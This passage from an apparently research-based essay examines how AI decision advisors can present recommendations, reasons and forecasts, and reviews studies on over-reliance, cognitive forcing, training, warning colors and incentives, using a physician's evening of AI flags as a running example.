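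Forethought presents its conclusions as very tentative. They are based on a couple of days spent comparing replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the replies the note's author hoped for, not on watching people make decisions. Nobody has shown that such questions lead to better choices, or how soon people stop reading them. If they work anything like clinical reminders, repeating them will do little good, so an advisor should probably ask once per decision, early enough for the person to act on the answer. The physician's advisor would ask at the start of the evening, before there are 20 flags on her screen, whether a colleague could take some of her patients.

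## Choosing what to show: recommendations, context and predicted consequences

An AI advisor can recommend an option, give reasons for it, supply background, or forecast what each option would lead to. These take different amounts of attention to read, and some are much easier to check than others. The table shows the decision about the patient in bay 5 in four formats, with invented figures.

| Format | What the physician reads | What she has to keep in mind | How she can check it |
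|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Give the blood thinner now. | One action | Make the whole decision again |
| Recommendation with reasons | Give the blood thinner now. A clot is likely (70%): low oxygen, fast pulse, knee operation ten days ago. No bleeding risk on record. | One action and about five facts, or fewer if she recognizes the pattern | Look up the facts, and think about what might be missing |
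| Context only | Low oxygen, fast pulse, knee operation ten days ago. Older records not available. | Three findings, one gap and the options she thinks of herself | Look up the facts; the decision is hers |
| Predicted consequences | Treat now: 4% chance of getting much worse, 6% of a serious bleed. Scan first: 10% and 4%. Watch and wait: 40% and 0%. | Six numbers, each tied to an option | Look up the facts behind the forecasts, but not the percentages themselves |

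Suppose this patient has an ulcer, which appears only in an old letter that the advisor couldn't read. The bare recommendation gives the physician no hint of it. If she checks the three findings in the second format, she will find them all true, but she could easily read "no bleeding risk on record" in the last sentence as "no bleeding risk". The context shows her that records are missing, so she may think to ask the patient, but she also has to work out the treatment herself. The forecasts would help her most if they were right, but they take up the most memory, and the 6% is far too low for this patient.

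Reasons take time to read, and that time is recovered only if they make checking quicker. In the earlier example, the physician had 40 minutes left after reading 20 flags, enough for 13 checks of 3 minutes each. If reasons add 15 seconds of reading to each flag, she has 35 minutes left. If they also help her find where to look and so halve the time for a check, she can check all 20 flags. If a check still takes 3 minutes, she has time for 11, two fewer than without the reasons.

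### The transparency model and its tests

Much of the research on what to show uses a model developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model lists what an automated system should show to support each of the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its predicted outcomes, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

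For bay 5, level 1 would be the plan to give a blood thinner, level 2 the findings that point to a clot, and level 3 the predicted consequences. Displays based on the model usually add each level to the ones below it, so experiments that compare these displays reveal more about the effect of adding information than about the effect of each kind alone.

In an early test, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct unmanned vehicles with an automated assistant that offered a first-choice plan and a backup for every mission. Everyone used three displays of increasing transparency. With each display, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the first choice wrong in three of eight missions. People performed better and trusted the assistant more as the displays revealed more, with no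 increase in response time or workload.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance had consistently improved with transparency across their studies, but results from the individual experiments are less consistent.

One line of this research used a simulated ground vehicle that travels with a squad of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students watch the vehicle on a screen and answer questions about it. A third of them saw only its current condition, such as its battery level. Another third also saw the hazards and favorable areas that explained changes in its condition. The rest saw all of this, plus the vehicle's expected final condition and which hazards were uncertain.

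When asked why the vehicle's condition had worsened, students who saw the hazards scored 86%, against 31% for those who saw only its condition. The gap is unsurprising, since the simplest display didn't contain the answer. Adding forecasts and uncertainty didn't improve awareness further, and workload didn't differ significantly among the three groups. But this was a poor test of forecasts, because most of the questions were about the present or the past, such as how many hazard zones were visible, and the students made no decisions that a forecast could have improved.

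*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) did test decisions. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and reading messages from a commander. Over three missions, an automated assistant suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could recognize the wrong ones from the commander's messages about whether a danger on the original route was real or had passed.

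One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the map showed possible dangers on the current route only. In the second, with another 60 people, the map also showed possible dangers on the suggested route, so the reasons were longer. The figures are the average number of wrong suggestions, out of six, that people accepted.

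| What came with the suggestion | Map of current route only | Map of both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| The reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| The reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds, probably because people could compare the reason with what the commander had told them. If the assistant gives avoiding fog as its reason and the commander has just reported that the fog is gone, the mistake is obvious.

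Adding the age of the information undid most of this gain. Someone who learns that a report is four hours old still has to decide how much that matters, and the display didn't help with that decision. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged complacency. People's trust ratings did not reveal the problem, because the group that saw only the reason made the fewest mistakes and reported the least trust in the assistant.

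In the second experiment, the three displays did not differ significantly. People who saw no reason accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, about as few as those who saw the reason in the first experiment. The fuller map seems to have had much the same effect as an explanation, though comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one.

With the fuller map, people who were shown no reason for a suggestion took about 11 seconds to correctly reject it, compared with 7.5 seconds without the fuller map. Their overall scores also imply that they turned down nearly a third of the correct suggestions. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, reports that people rejected more suggestions with the fuller map whatever else the display showed. More context may therefore replace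 some over-reliance with under-reliance.

People with less working memory accepted more wrong suggestions in the second experiment, but working memory explained only about 8% of the variation. Showing reasons did not raise workload in either experiment. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports a similar result for autonomous collision avoidance, where transparency affected awareness and performance but not mental workload.

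### The aviators and the extra panel

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report dated November 2025, reached a very different conclusion. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, watching warning lights and answering radio calls. When the software estimated that an aviator had too much to do, it either suggested automating one of the tasks or took one over without asking.

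In the transparent condition, a panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. In the opaque condition, aviators saw only the automation switches. Each aviator spent 10 minutes in each of the four combinations of display and handover.

Most of the averages in Vogl and colleagues' results don't support their conclusions that the transparent display raised workload and that the opaque one helped aviators better understand the situation and predict what would happen next. The figures below combine the two kinds of handover.

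| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Better average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | Almost identical |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Transparent |
| Watching the warning lights | 65 | 67 | Transparent |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Opaque |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Transparent |

The confusion may come from the researchers reversing the sign of several performance measures so that a higher number would always mean more workload, which makes it easy to mistake a worse result for a better one. Unless the table of averages is mislabeled, the study is weak evidence that the panel overloaded anyone. The projection scores also aren't a good measure of forecasting, since one question was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating.

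The drop in comprehension matches the conclusion, and most of it occurred when the software took tasks without asking. In that condition, comprehension was 0.57 with the panel and 0.70 without it. When aviators could decide for themselves, it was 0.82 with the panel and 0.85 without it.

Letting aviators decide on handovers had clearer benefits than either display. Average comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and aviators also did much better on the radio task when handovers were voluntary. Part of the difference in comprehension may be due to a question about which tasks had been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who handed them over personally.

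With voluntary handovers, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated (13% against 26%). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. But the automation was set to score only about 80% on this task, and its reliability never changed, so the aviators could equally have been complacent. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to vary the reliability and see whether aviators watched more closely when the automation got worse.

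Even if the panel did burden the aviators, the earlier results could still hold, because the situations differed. The panel showed the software's estimate of the aviator's workload, which does little to help someone judge whether a particular suggestion is wrong. In the convoy experiment, by contrast, people could compare the assistant's reason with a message they had just read.

The aviators also had four tasks running continuously, so every glance at the panel took attention from something else. The convoy simulation paused once people acknowledged a suggestion, so they could read the reason without missing anything. A physician's evening is more like the aviators' situation than the convoy simulation.

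Finally, the panel stayed on the screen throughout. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such detail only on request when demands are high. That sounds sensible, but they didn't test a panel that aviators could open and close.

### Reasons a person can check

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The convoy experiment fits this claim, and so do the maze experiments, where a highlighted path helped but written directions did not.

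Many explanations fail this test. Suppose the advisor's explanation is that it gave most weight to the patient's oxygen level and age. This may accurately describe how it reached its answer, but the physician can't use it to find out whether there is a clot. With a link to the oxygen readings and the surgeon's note, she could go directly to the evidence.

How hard the decision is also matters, though the evidence seems mixed. In a 2024 experiment with 34 people, Zhang and colleagues found that explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The highlighted path, however, helped most in the hardest mazes. Both results make sense if the decisions were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. Someone who lacks the knowledge to make a difficult diagnosis may be no better at judging the reasons for it. If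 so, explanations should help most when the answer takes a lot of work to find but is easy to recognize.

Predicted effects can be part of a useful explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed which conditions, such as rain, the system had taken into account and how they would affect each plan. Students who had this display used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. Because the display combined reasons with predicted effects, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

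The same paper reviews earlier studies in which fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the advice. In two of them, people improved more at accepting correct advice than at rejecting wrong advice. In a third, they rejected wrong advice less often. Average accuracy can hide this problem.

Suppose an advisor is right in 90 of 100 cases, and adding an explanation raises the share of correct advice that people accept from 80% to 90% and the share of wrong advice they accept from 30% to 50%. If people who reject wrong advice find the right answer, correct decisions rise from 79 to 86, but people follow wrong advice in five cases instead of three. If rejecting correct advice does one unit of harm and following wrong advice does ten, total harm rises from 48 units to 59, even though more decisions are correct.

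Showing how confident the advisor is may not prevent this. In the experiment with the 131 students, about half also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which made no difference overall. When the system's confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, took longer and reported more workload.

To see why the gains and losses can cancel out, suppose 40 of 100 low-confidence flags are wrong. If the label only makes the physician reject ten more flags at random, she avoids four errors and loses six good recommendations on average. The label is valuable if she uses it to choose which flags to check, but people don't always do this. In an aircraft-icing experiment described in the paper, a common strategy among pilots was to disagree with any low-confidence advice.

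### Evidence for and against, and briefings that open on request

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed leaving out the recommendation. The person considers possible answers, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. If the person is considering treating the patient in bay 5 now, the advisor might list the low oxygen and the recent operation as evidence for it, and the lack of a scan and the missing older records as evidence against it.

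A list that includes the case against treatment is attractive mainly because it gives the physician a reason to keep investigating. In Chen, Lin and Huang's model, accurate advice removed that reason.

It also takes more of her attention. Three options with two points for and two against each make twelve items, as many as the twelve values that overloaded working memory. If each item takes 5 seconds to read, she spends a minute on each case before weighing anything. Over 20 flags, that adds up to 20 minutes, enough time for six or seven 3-minute checks. She also can't just count the points, because one ulcer may outweigh three good reasons to treat.

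A version that takes less of her attention would have her name the option she favors and show her only the evidence on that one, which cuts twelve items to four. But if she starts with the wrong option, she may learn what is wrong with it without ever seeing the case for a better one. Designers should probably show evidence on every option only for a few decisions where the stakes are high and she has some time. Even then, they should check for the under-reliance that came with the fuller map in the convoy experiments.

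Layering the material can also reduce how much people have to read. A one-line summary might come first, then the reasons and forecasts, then the records themselves. In January 2026, Forethought sketched a briefing tool along these lines, called "deep briefing". It is an untested proposal, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and plausibility.

Suppose a full briefing takes 45 seconds to read, so 20 flags take 15 minutes. If the briefings are layered, the physician reads a 10-second summary of every case and spends another 40 seconds on each of the five she opens. This takes under 7 minutes and saves about 8, which is almost enough for three more checks.

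The danger is that the 15 briefings she leaves closed may contain something important. If each has a 1% chance of containing a detail that would have prevented a loss of 600 minutes, leaving them closed loses an average of 15 × 0.01 × 600 = 90 minutes, far more than the layers save. She opens a layer only if the summary gives her a reason to, so any fact that could reverse the recommendation has to be in the summary. For bay 5, the summary should include "older records not available", while the exact pulse can go in the second layer.

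### How forecasts mislead

Forecasts are harder to check than reasons. The physician can confirm that the patient had a knee operation, but not that the risk of bleeding is 6%. If the patient bleeds, the 6% estimate may still have been right, and the physician will never see what would have happened under the other options.

A single number on a screen, such as "6.0%", can look much more exact than it is. Suppose the 6% comes from 50 similar patients who received the drug, three of whom had a serious bleed. At the usual 95% confidence level, a group that small is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

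Giving a range for every forecast is more honest, but it doubles the number of values. The designer can avoid this by working out whether the range would change the choice. Assume that getting much worse and bleeding seriously are equally bad. Treating now lowers the chance of getting much worse from 10% to 4%, a benefit of 6 percentage points. The disadvantage is that the 30% of patients without a clot also receive the drug, whereas a scan would have spared them. If the bleeding risk for those who get the drug is *b*, treating now is better when

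0.3 × *b* < 6%, which means *b* < 20%

The whole range from 1% to 17% is below 20%, so the physician doesn't need to see it. The advisor could instead write "treat now, unless the bleeding risk is above 20%". She then has one number to remember and knows what to check.

Suppose the ulcer raises the bleeding risk to 30%. The total chance of serious harm is then 34% if she treats now (4% + 30%) and 31% if she scans first (10% + 0.7 × 30%), so the recommendation should have been to scan first.

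The range did not account for this, because it covered only chance variation among patients like the 50. Physicians had probably avoided giving the drug to people with known ulcers, so those 50 were already at lower risk than average. Collecting records from thousands more patients treated in the same way would narrow the range but would not correct the mistake.

When an advisor doesn't know whether a patient has an ulcer, giving both risks is more useful than giving their average. It could write "6%, or 30% with an ulcer; older records not available", and the physician could then ask the patient. If one patient in ten has an unrecorded ulcer, the average risk is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%, which is too high for nine of the patients and much too low for the tenth.

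Forecasts can also mislead by leaving out an option. Suppose she could scan first and then, if there is a clot, use a short-acting blood thinner that she can stop at the first sign of bleeding. If this halves an ulcer patient's bleeding risk to 15%, the total chance of serious harm falls to about 21% (10% + 0.7 × 15%), much lower than for any of the three options on her screen. She could therefore choose badly even if every forecast in the table were accurate, and seeing three options laid out neatly may make her less likely to think of a fourth.

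Leaving out a consequence has the same effect as assuming that the options don't differ on it. Treating now and scanning first both involve a scan, so the risk of kidney damage from the dye doesn't help in choosing between them. But omitting it makes both look better than they should compared with watching and waiting. A designer shortening the list can safely drop consequences that are the same for every option, but should be careful about dropping any others.

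When an advisor recommends the option with the best forecast, that forecast tends to be too optimistic, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose three treatments each have a true risk of 10%, but each forecast is independently equally likely to be 6% or 14%. The advisor recommends the treatment with the lowest forecast, which will be 6% unless all three are 14%, and that happens one time in eight. The recommended treatment's forecast risk will therefore average 7%, although its true risk is 10%.

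When an advisor picks the option with the best forecast, that forecast tends to be too optimistic. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the advisor compares more options or has less data about each. The usual remedy is to move each forecast toward the average for similar treatments, and further when there is little data.

An advisor's choice of which reasons to show can also mislead. Suppose ten facts bear on a decision, five on each side. An advisor that picks an option and then shows only the three strongest facts in its favor makes a balanced case look one-sided. If the physician checks all three, she will find them true and may become more confident in the recommendation. A designer could reserve one line for the strongest point against the recommendation, which the physician could read in a few seconds. In bay 5, that line would be "bleeding history unknown".

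## Getting people to check without overloading them

A line such as "bleeding history unknown" helps only if the physician acts on it. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that keeping a human in the loop assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Designers have tried to improve this review by holding back the advice, asking questions, training people, adding warning colors, paying for independent work and adjusting prompts to workload. Most of these measures take some of the attention needed for checking.

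### Answering first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept advice. Medicine and aviation did this with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" long before AI advisors existed.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of forcing online. People looked at photos of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, and with what. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The figures below come from 199 people and combine the three kinds of forcing, which didn't differ significantly.

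| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than those who had no AI. Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, so it probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

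That 5-point gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. But if following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, forcing is worthwhile, ignoring the time it takes, when the AI is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time. Forcing therefore makes more sense for decisions about blood thinners than for decisions about follow-up appointments.

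People didn't find the task harder with forcing, though they found the system more complex. Those who most wanted to make frequent use of the system tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so the version users like best may be the wrong one for a designer to choose.

How much time forcing takes depends on the kind. A 30-second wait on each of 20 flags adds up to 10 minutes, as long as three checks, and a busy physician will probably turn to another patient while she waits. Requiring her to answer before she sees the advice takes longer. If she needs 2 minutes to form her own view of each case, all 20 flags would take the entire 40 minutes she had for checking, while the four most serious would take 8. A button that reveals the advice takes almost no time, but on a bad evening she may never press it.

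Answering first also helps the physician see where to check, because she can look at the cases where she and the advisor disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, she is wrong 15% of the time, the advisor is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 22% of cases, or four or five out of 20, and agree on a wrong answer in only 1.5%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar system, in which the clinician and the AI diagnose the patient separately before the AI writes a synthesis. But if both work from a chart that doesn't mention the ulcer, their errors won't be independent, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence that they are right.

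Answering first also seems to work under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the hurried participants over-relied on the AI less when they had to answer first.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise cites earlier work in which people high in this trait benefited more from forcing. Forcing may therefore be least effective for people who tend not to check the AI's advice.

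### Asking what the advice assumes

An advisor can ask people a question about its advice instead of delaying it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error to test whether people would catch it. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps.

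One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it, choosing from a list or using their own words. Another group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied least, and those who answered the "what if" question over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that was asked no question. This is a reason to prefer the assumptions question to the "what if" question, but much weaker evidence that asking a question is better than asking none.

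Ghosh and colleagues also report a regression that seems to contradict their main conclusion. In it, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who were asked about assumptions as for people who were asked nothing, yet those asked about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy of the four groups. The regression ranks all four groups in the reverse order of their raw accuracy. It also shows better performance on the tasks with errors, where raw accuracy was lower. The most likely explanation is that accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in the regression, in which case asking about assumptions did help. Until someone confirms this, it is uncertain whether asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

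The questions didn't significantly raise people's ratings of their overall workload. People found the question about assumptions less demanding on its own than the two questions together. They rated the pair as more helpful, although using both didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the "what if" question "more mental work than I expected". Another had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. Prompted by the question about assumptions, this person went back to the plan and saw that the AI had assumed access to information nobody had given it.

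The physician in bay 5 needs a prompt like that. Asking her "What does this recommendation assume about bleeding?" could lead her to ask the patient about ulcers. But in the experiment, a language model wrote most of the options, so some of the benefit may have come from hints in them. An advisor that hasn't accounted for an ulcer won't include one in the options it writes.

More elaborate questions may not be worth the time they take to read. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six additions to an AI system's advice. AI-generated questions had a higher information load than visual explanations and did not significantly improve accuracy, while showing the AI's confidence did improve it.

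### What training can and can't do

Training is appealing because it takes no attention during a shift, but it takes a lot of time beforehand. A 20-hour course takes as long as 400 three-minute checks. If it prevented one 60-minute loss a week, it would save as much time as it took in 20 weeks.

In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians trained to use AI resist its wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians got recommendations with no errors, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately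 put errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

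These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the average gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores came entirely from the other three, where the gap would have been about 23 points. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, because the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case.

The trial shows that physicians still have a serious problem after 20 hours of instruction, but not that training is useless. Everyone in it was trained, so it can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice.

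Long experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

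A course may work better if people practice on the advisor itself. Alami found that training reduced blind reliance, and that real-time training through the system's own explanations could improve performance and calibrate trust as effectively as traditional guided training. This could replace some classroom hours, but learning this way during a shift uses attention that people may need for patients, so a quiet shift would be better. Practice should also include seeded errors, because trainees who see only good advice are in much the same position as the radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

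### Warning colors

In a second trial, the group in Pakistan added a nudge, a small change in how information appears that leaves people free to choose. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI use to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without the nudge. The physicians again worked through six cases, three with deliberately inserted errors, and could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

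The nudge began with a line giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set realistic expectations. Below it, each recommendation came with a percentage and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Even the green light came with a warning to be careful.

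Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. Since the score covers all six cases, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors, or whether the colors also made physicians reject some good advice. The trial also can't show the effect of each part of the nudge alone, because everyone with the nudge got both.

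The traffic light takes very little of the physician's attention, and it can save her time by showing her where to check. Suppose two of her 20 flags are wrong, and the six that the advisor marks red include 1.6 of the wrong ones on average. If each check takes three minutes and has an 80% chance of catching the error in a wrong flag, checking the six red flags takes 18 minutes and catches 64% of all errors. Checking 13 flags at random takes 39 minutes and catches 52%.

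Unlike forcing, which makes the physician think harder, the colors give her new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. They fail when those models make the same mistake as the advisor. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. In bay 5, all the models would read the same chart, without the old letter about the ulcer, so they might well all agree on the blood thinner and turn the light green. Before relying on the colors, a designer should test them on errors the advisor makes on its own.

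Rewording the advice takes even less attention because it adds no extra step to click through. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same system only flagged signs of risk in the case and left people to decide on the response, their decisions stayed as unbiased as without AI.

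### Paying people to think for themselves

People may also follow weak advice because thinking for themselves isn't worth the time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) show in *When Thinking Pays Off* that the trade-off between time and errors described earlier can cause this even when people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Suppose a physician is right 90% of the time alone and the advisor is right 85% of the time. Deciding alone takes her 6 extra minutes, and an error is as bad as losing 60 minutes. Following the advisor saves 6 minutes, and its extra errors are only as bad as losing 3 minutes on average, so she follows it even though she is more accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest a bonus for correct independent answers, equal to the effort of deciding alone divided by the chance of being right. Here the bonus is worth about 6.7 minutes (6 / 0.9), and with it she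 would follow the advisor only when it is at least as accurate as she is.

In one experiment, 180 online workers had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 3 more if they chose it themselves. The last group earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 6 more if they chose it themselves on an image where the AI had low confidence. The most anyone could earn was the same in each group.

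| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Images right (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but the evidence that they improved decisions is weak. The differences in overall accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would not be statistically significant on an ordinary test with 60 people in each group. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but their analysis gave more weight to people with more consistent results. The 7-point gain where people tend to beat the AI is more promising but would also be uncertain on an ordinary test.

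The targeted bonus also raised cognitive load, and people finished fewer images. Although this group had the highest accuracy, they got about one fewer image right than people with no bonus, calculated as accuracy times the number of images finished. If every unfinished image were a waiting patient, they would have helped the fewest people.

Bonuses can also reward the wrong behavior. Some people chose to answer for themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. With a bonus on every image, 45% of responses fit this pattern, compared with 17% with no bonus. Some people may have agreed with the AI, but several admitted doing it for the bonus. Where the AI tends to beat humans, people accepted its answer 52% of the time with the targeted bonus, compared with 73% with no bonus.

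Such a scheme would be hard for a hospital to run, because it would have to find out whether each decision was right, which can take days, and how much effort the decision took. A bonus that depends on the advisor's confidence also disappears when the advisor is confidently wrong. Feedback may be easier to provide than money. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received both, though nobody knows which one helped.

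### Prompts that follow workload

A system that detects how busy someone is could adjust its prompts accordingly. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an assistant that measures skin conductance and mouse movements during demanding online tasks and offers help when it detects overload. It sets its thresholds separately for each person and keeps updating them.

People got 41% of tasks right at baseline, 55% when help came at random moments, and 62% when it came at moments of detected overload. Randomly timed help therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement, and timing it to overload added the other 7 percentage points. When the researchers deliberately mistimed the help, people got 51% right, and the poor timing also caused stress and frustration.

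The assistant offered help with the task, however, whereas a prompt to check adds work. Offering an overloaded person more help makes sense, but asking her to do more checking may not. Yet an advisor that drops every prompt when she is busy will leave her unprotected when she is most likely to accept a bad recommendation.

A better approach is to raise the threshold for prompting her as her time becomes more valuable. The earlier table ranks four flags by how much loss each minute of checking avoids. If a minute of her time is worth 2 minutes of avoided loss, the advisor should prompt her to check everything except the follow-up appointment. On an evening when a minute is worth 10 minutes of avoided loss, it should prompt her only about the antibiotic and the blood thinner, and send the spinal infection flag to a colleague.

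Adjusting prompts to workload depends on measuring workload correctly. Skin conductance can mislead because it rises with sweating, and people also sweat when they are hot, frightened or hurrying. Suppose a physician is overloaded a quarter of the time, and a detector flags 80% of those moments but also 20% of the others. About 43% of its flags will be wrong. If the prompts stop at each flag, she will get none in a fifth of the moments when she has time to check.

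Asking her how busy she is would avoid some of these errors but add another interruption. For this reason, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems for emergency response infer people's mental and emotional state without asking, and adapt their explanations to it. Their framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show that such inferences are accurate enough. Simple counts from the hospital's software, such as waiting patients and unsigned orders, may be a safer start, because she can see where they come from and correct them. She should also be able to override the setting, since aviators understood the situation better when they could decide whether to hand a task to automation.

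### When prompts become routine

Most of these measures demand more attention from a physician who already fails to check because she is short of it. After a few weeks, she may also click through a prompt without reading it, as clinicians do with repeated reminders. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

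Asking a question that takes 15 seconds on each of 20 flags takes the time she needs for two of her 13 checks, as would spending 15 seconds per flag reading unhelpful reasons. If 10% of the advice is wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, those two checks would have caught 8% of the errors in the 20 flags. The question does harm unless it helps her catch more than that. Asking it on only the five most serious flags takes a little over a minute and displaces at most one check.

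Nobody knows yet how quickly the benefit wears off. Participants spent 15 minutes on average in Buçinca and colleagues' study and about an hour in Ghosh and colleagues', and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study saw six cases each. The AI's advice contained errors in half of those cases, far more than a physician would expect from an advisor good enough to use. Physicians are likely to pay attention to warnings for longer if the warnings are right half the time than if they are right once in 50 times.

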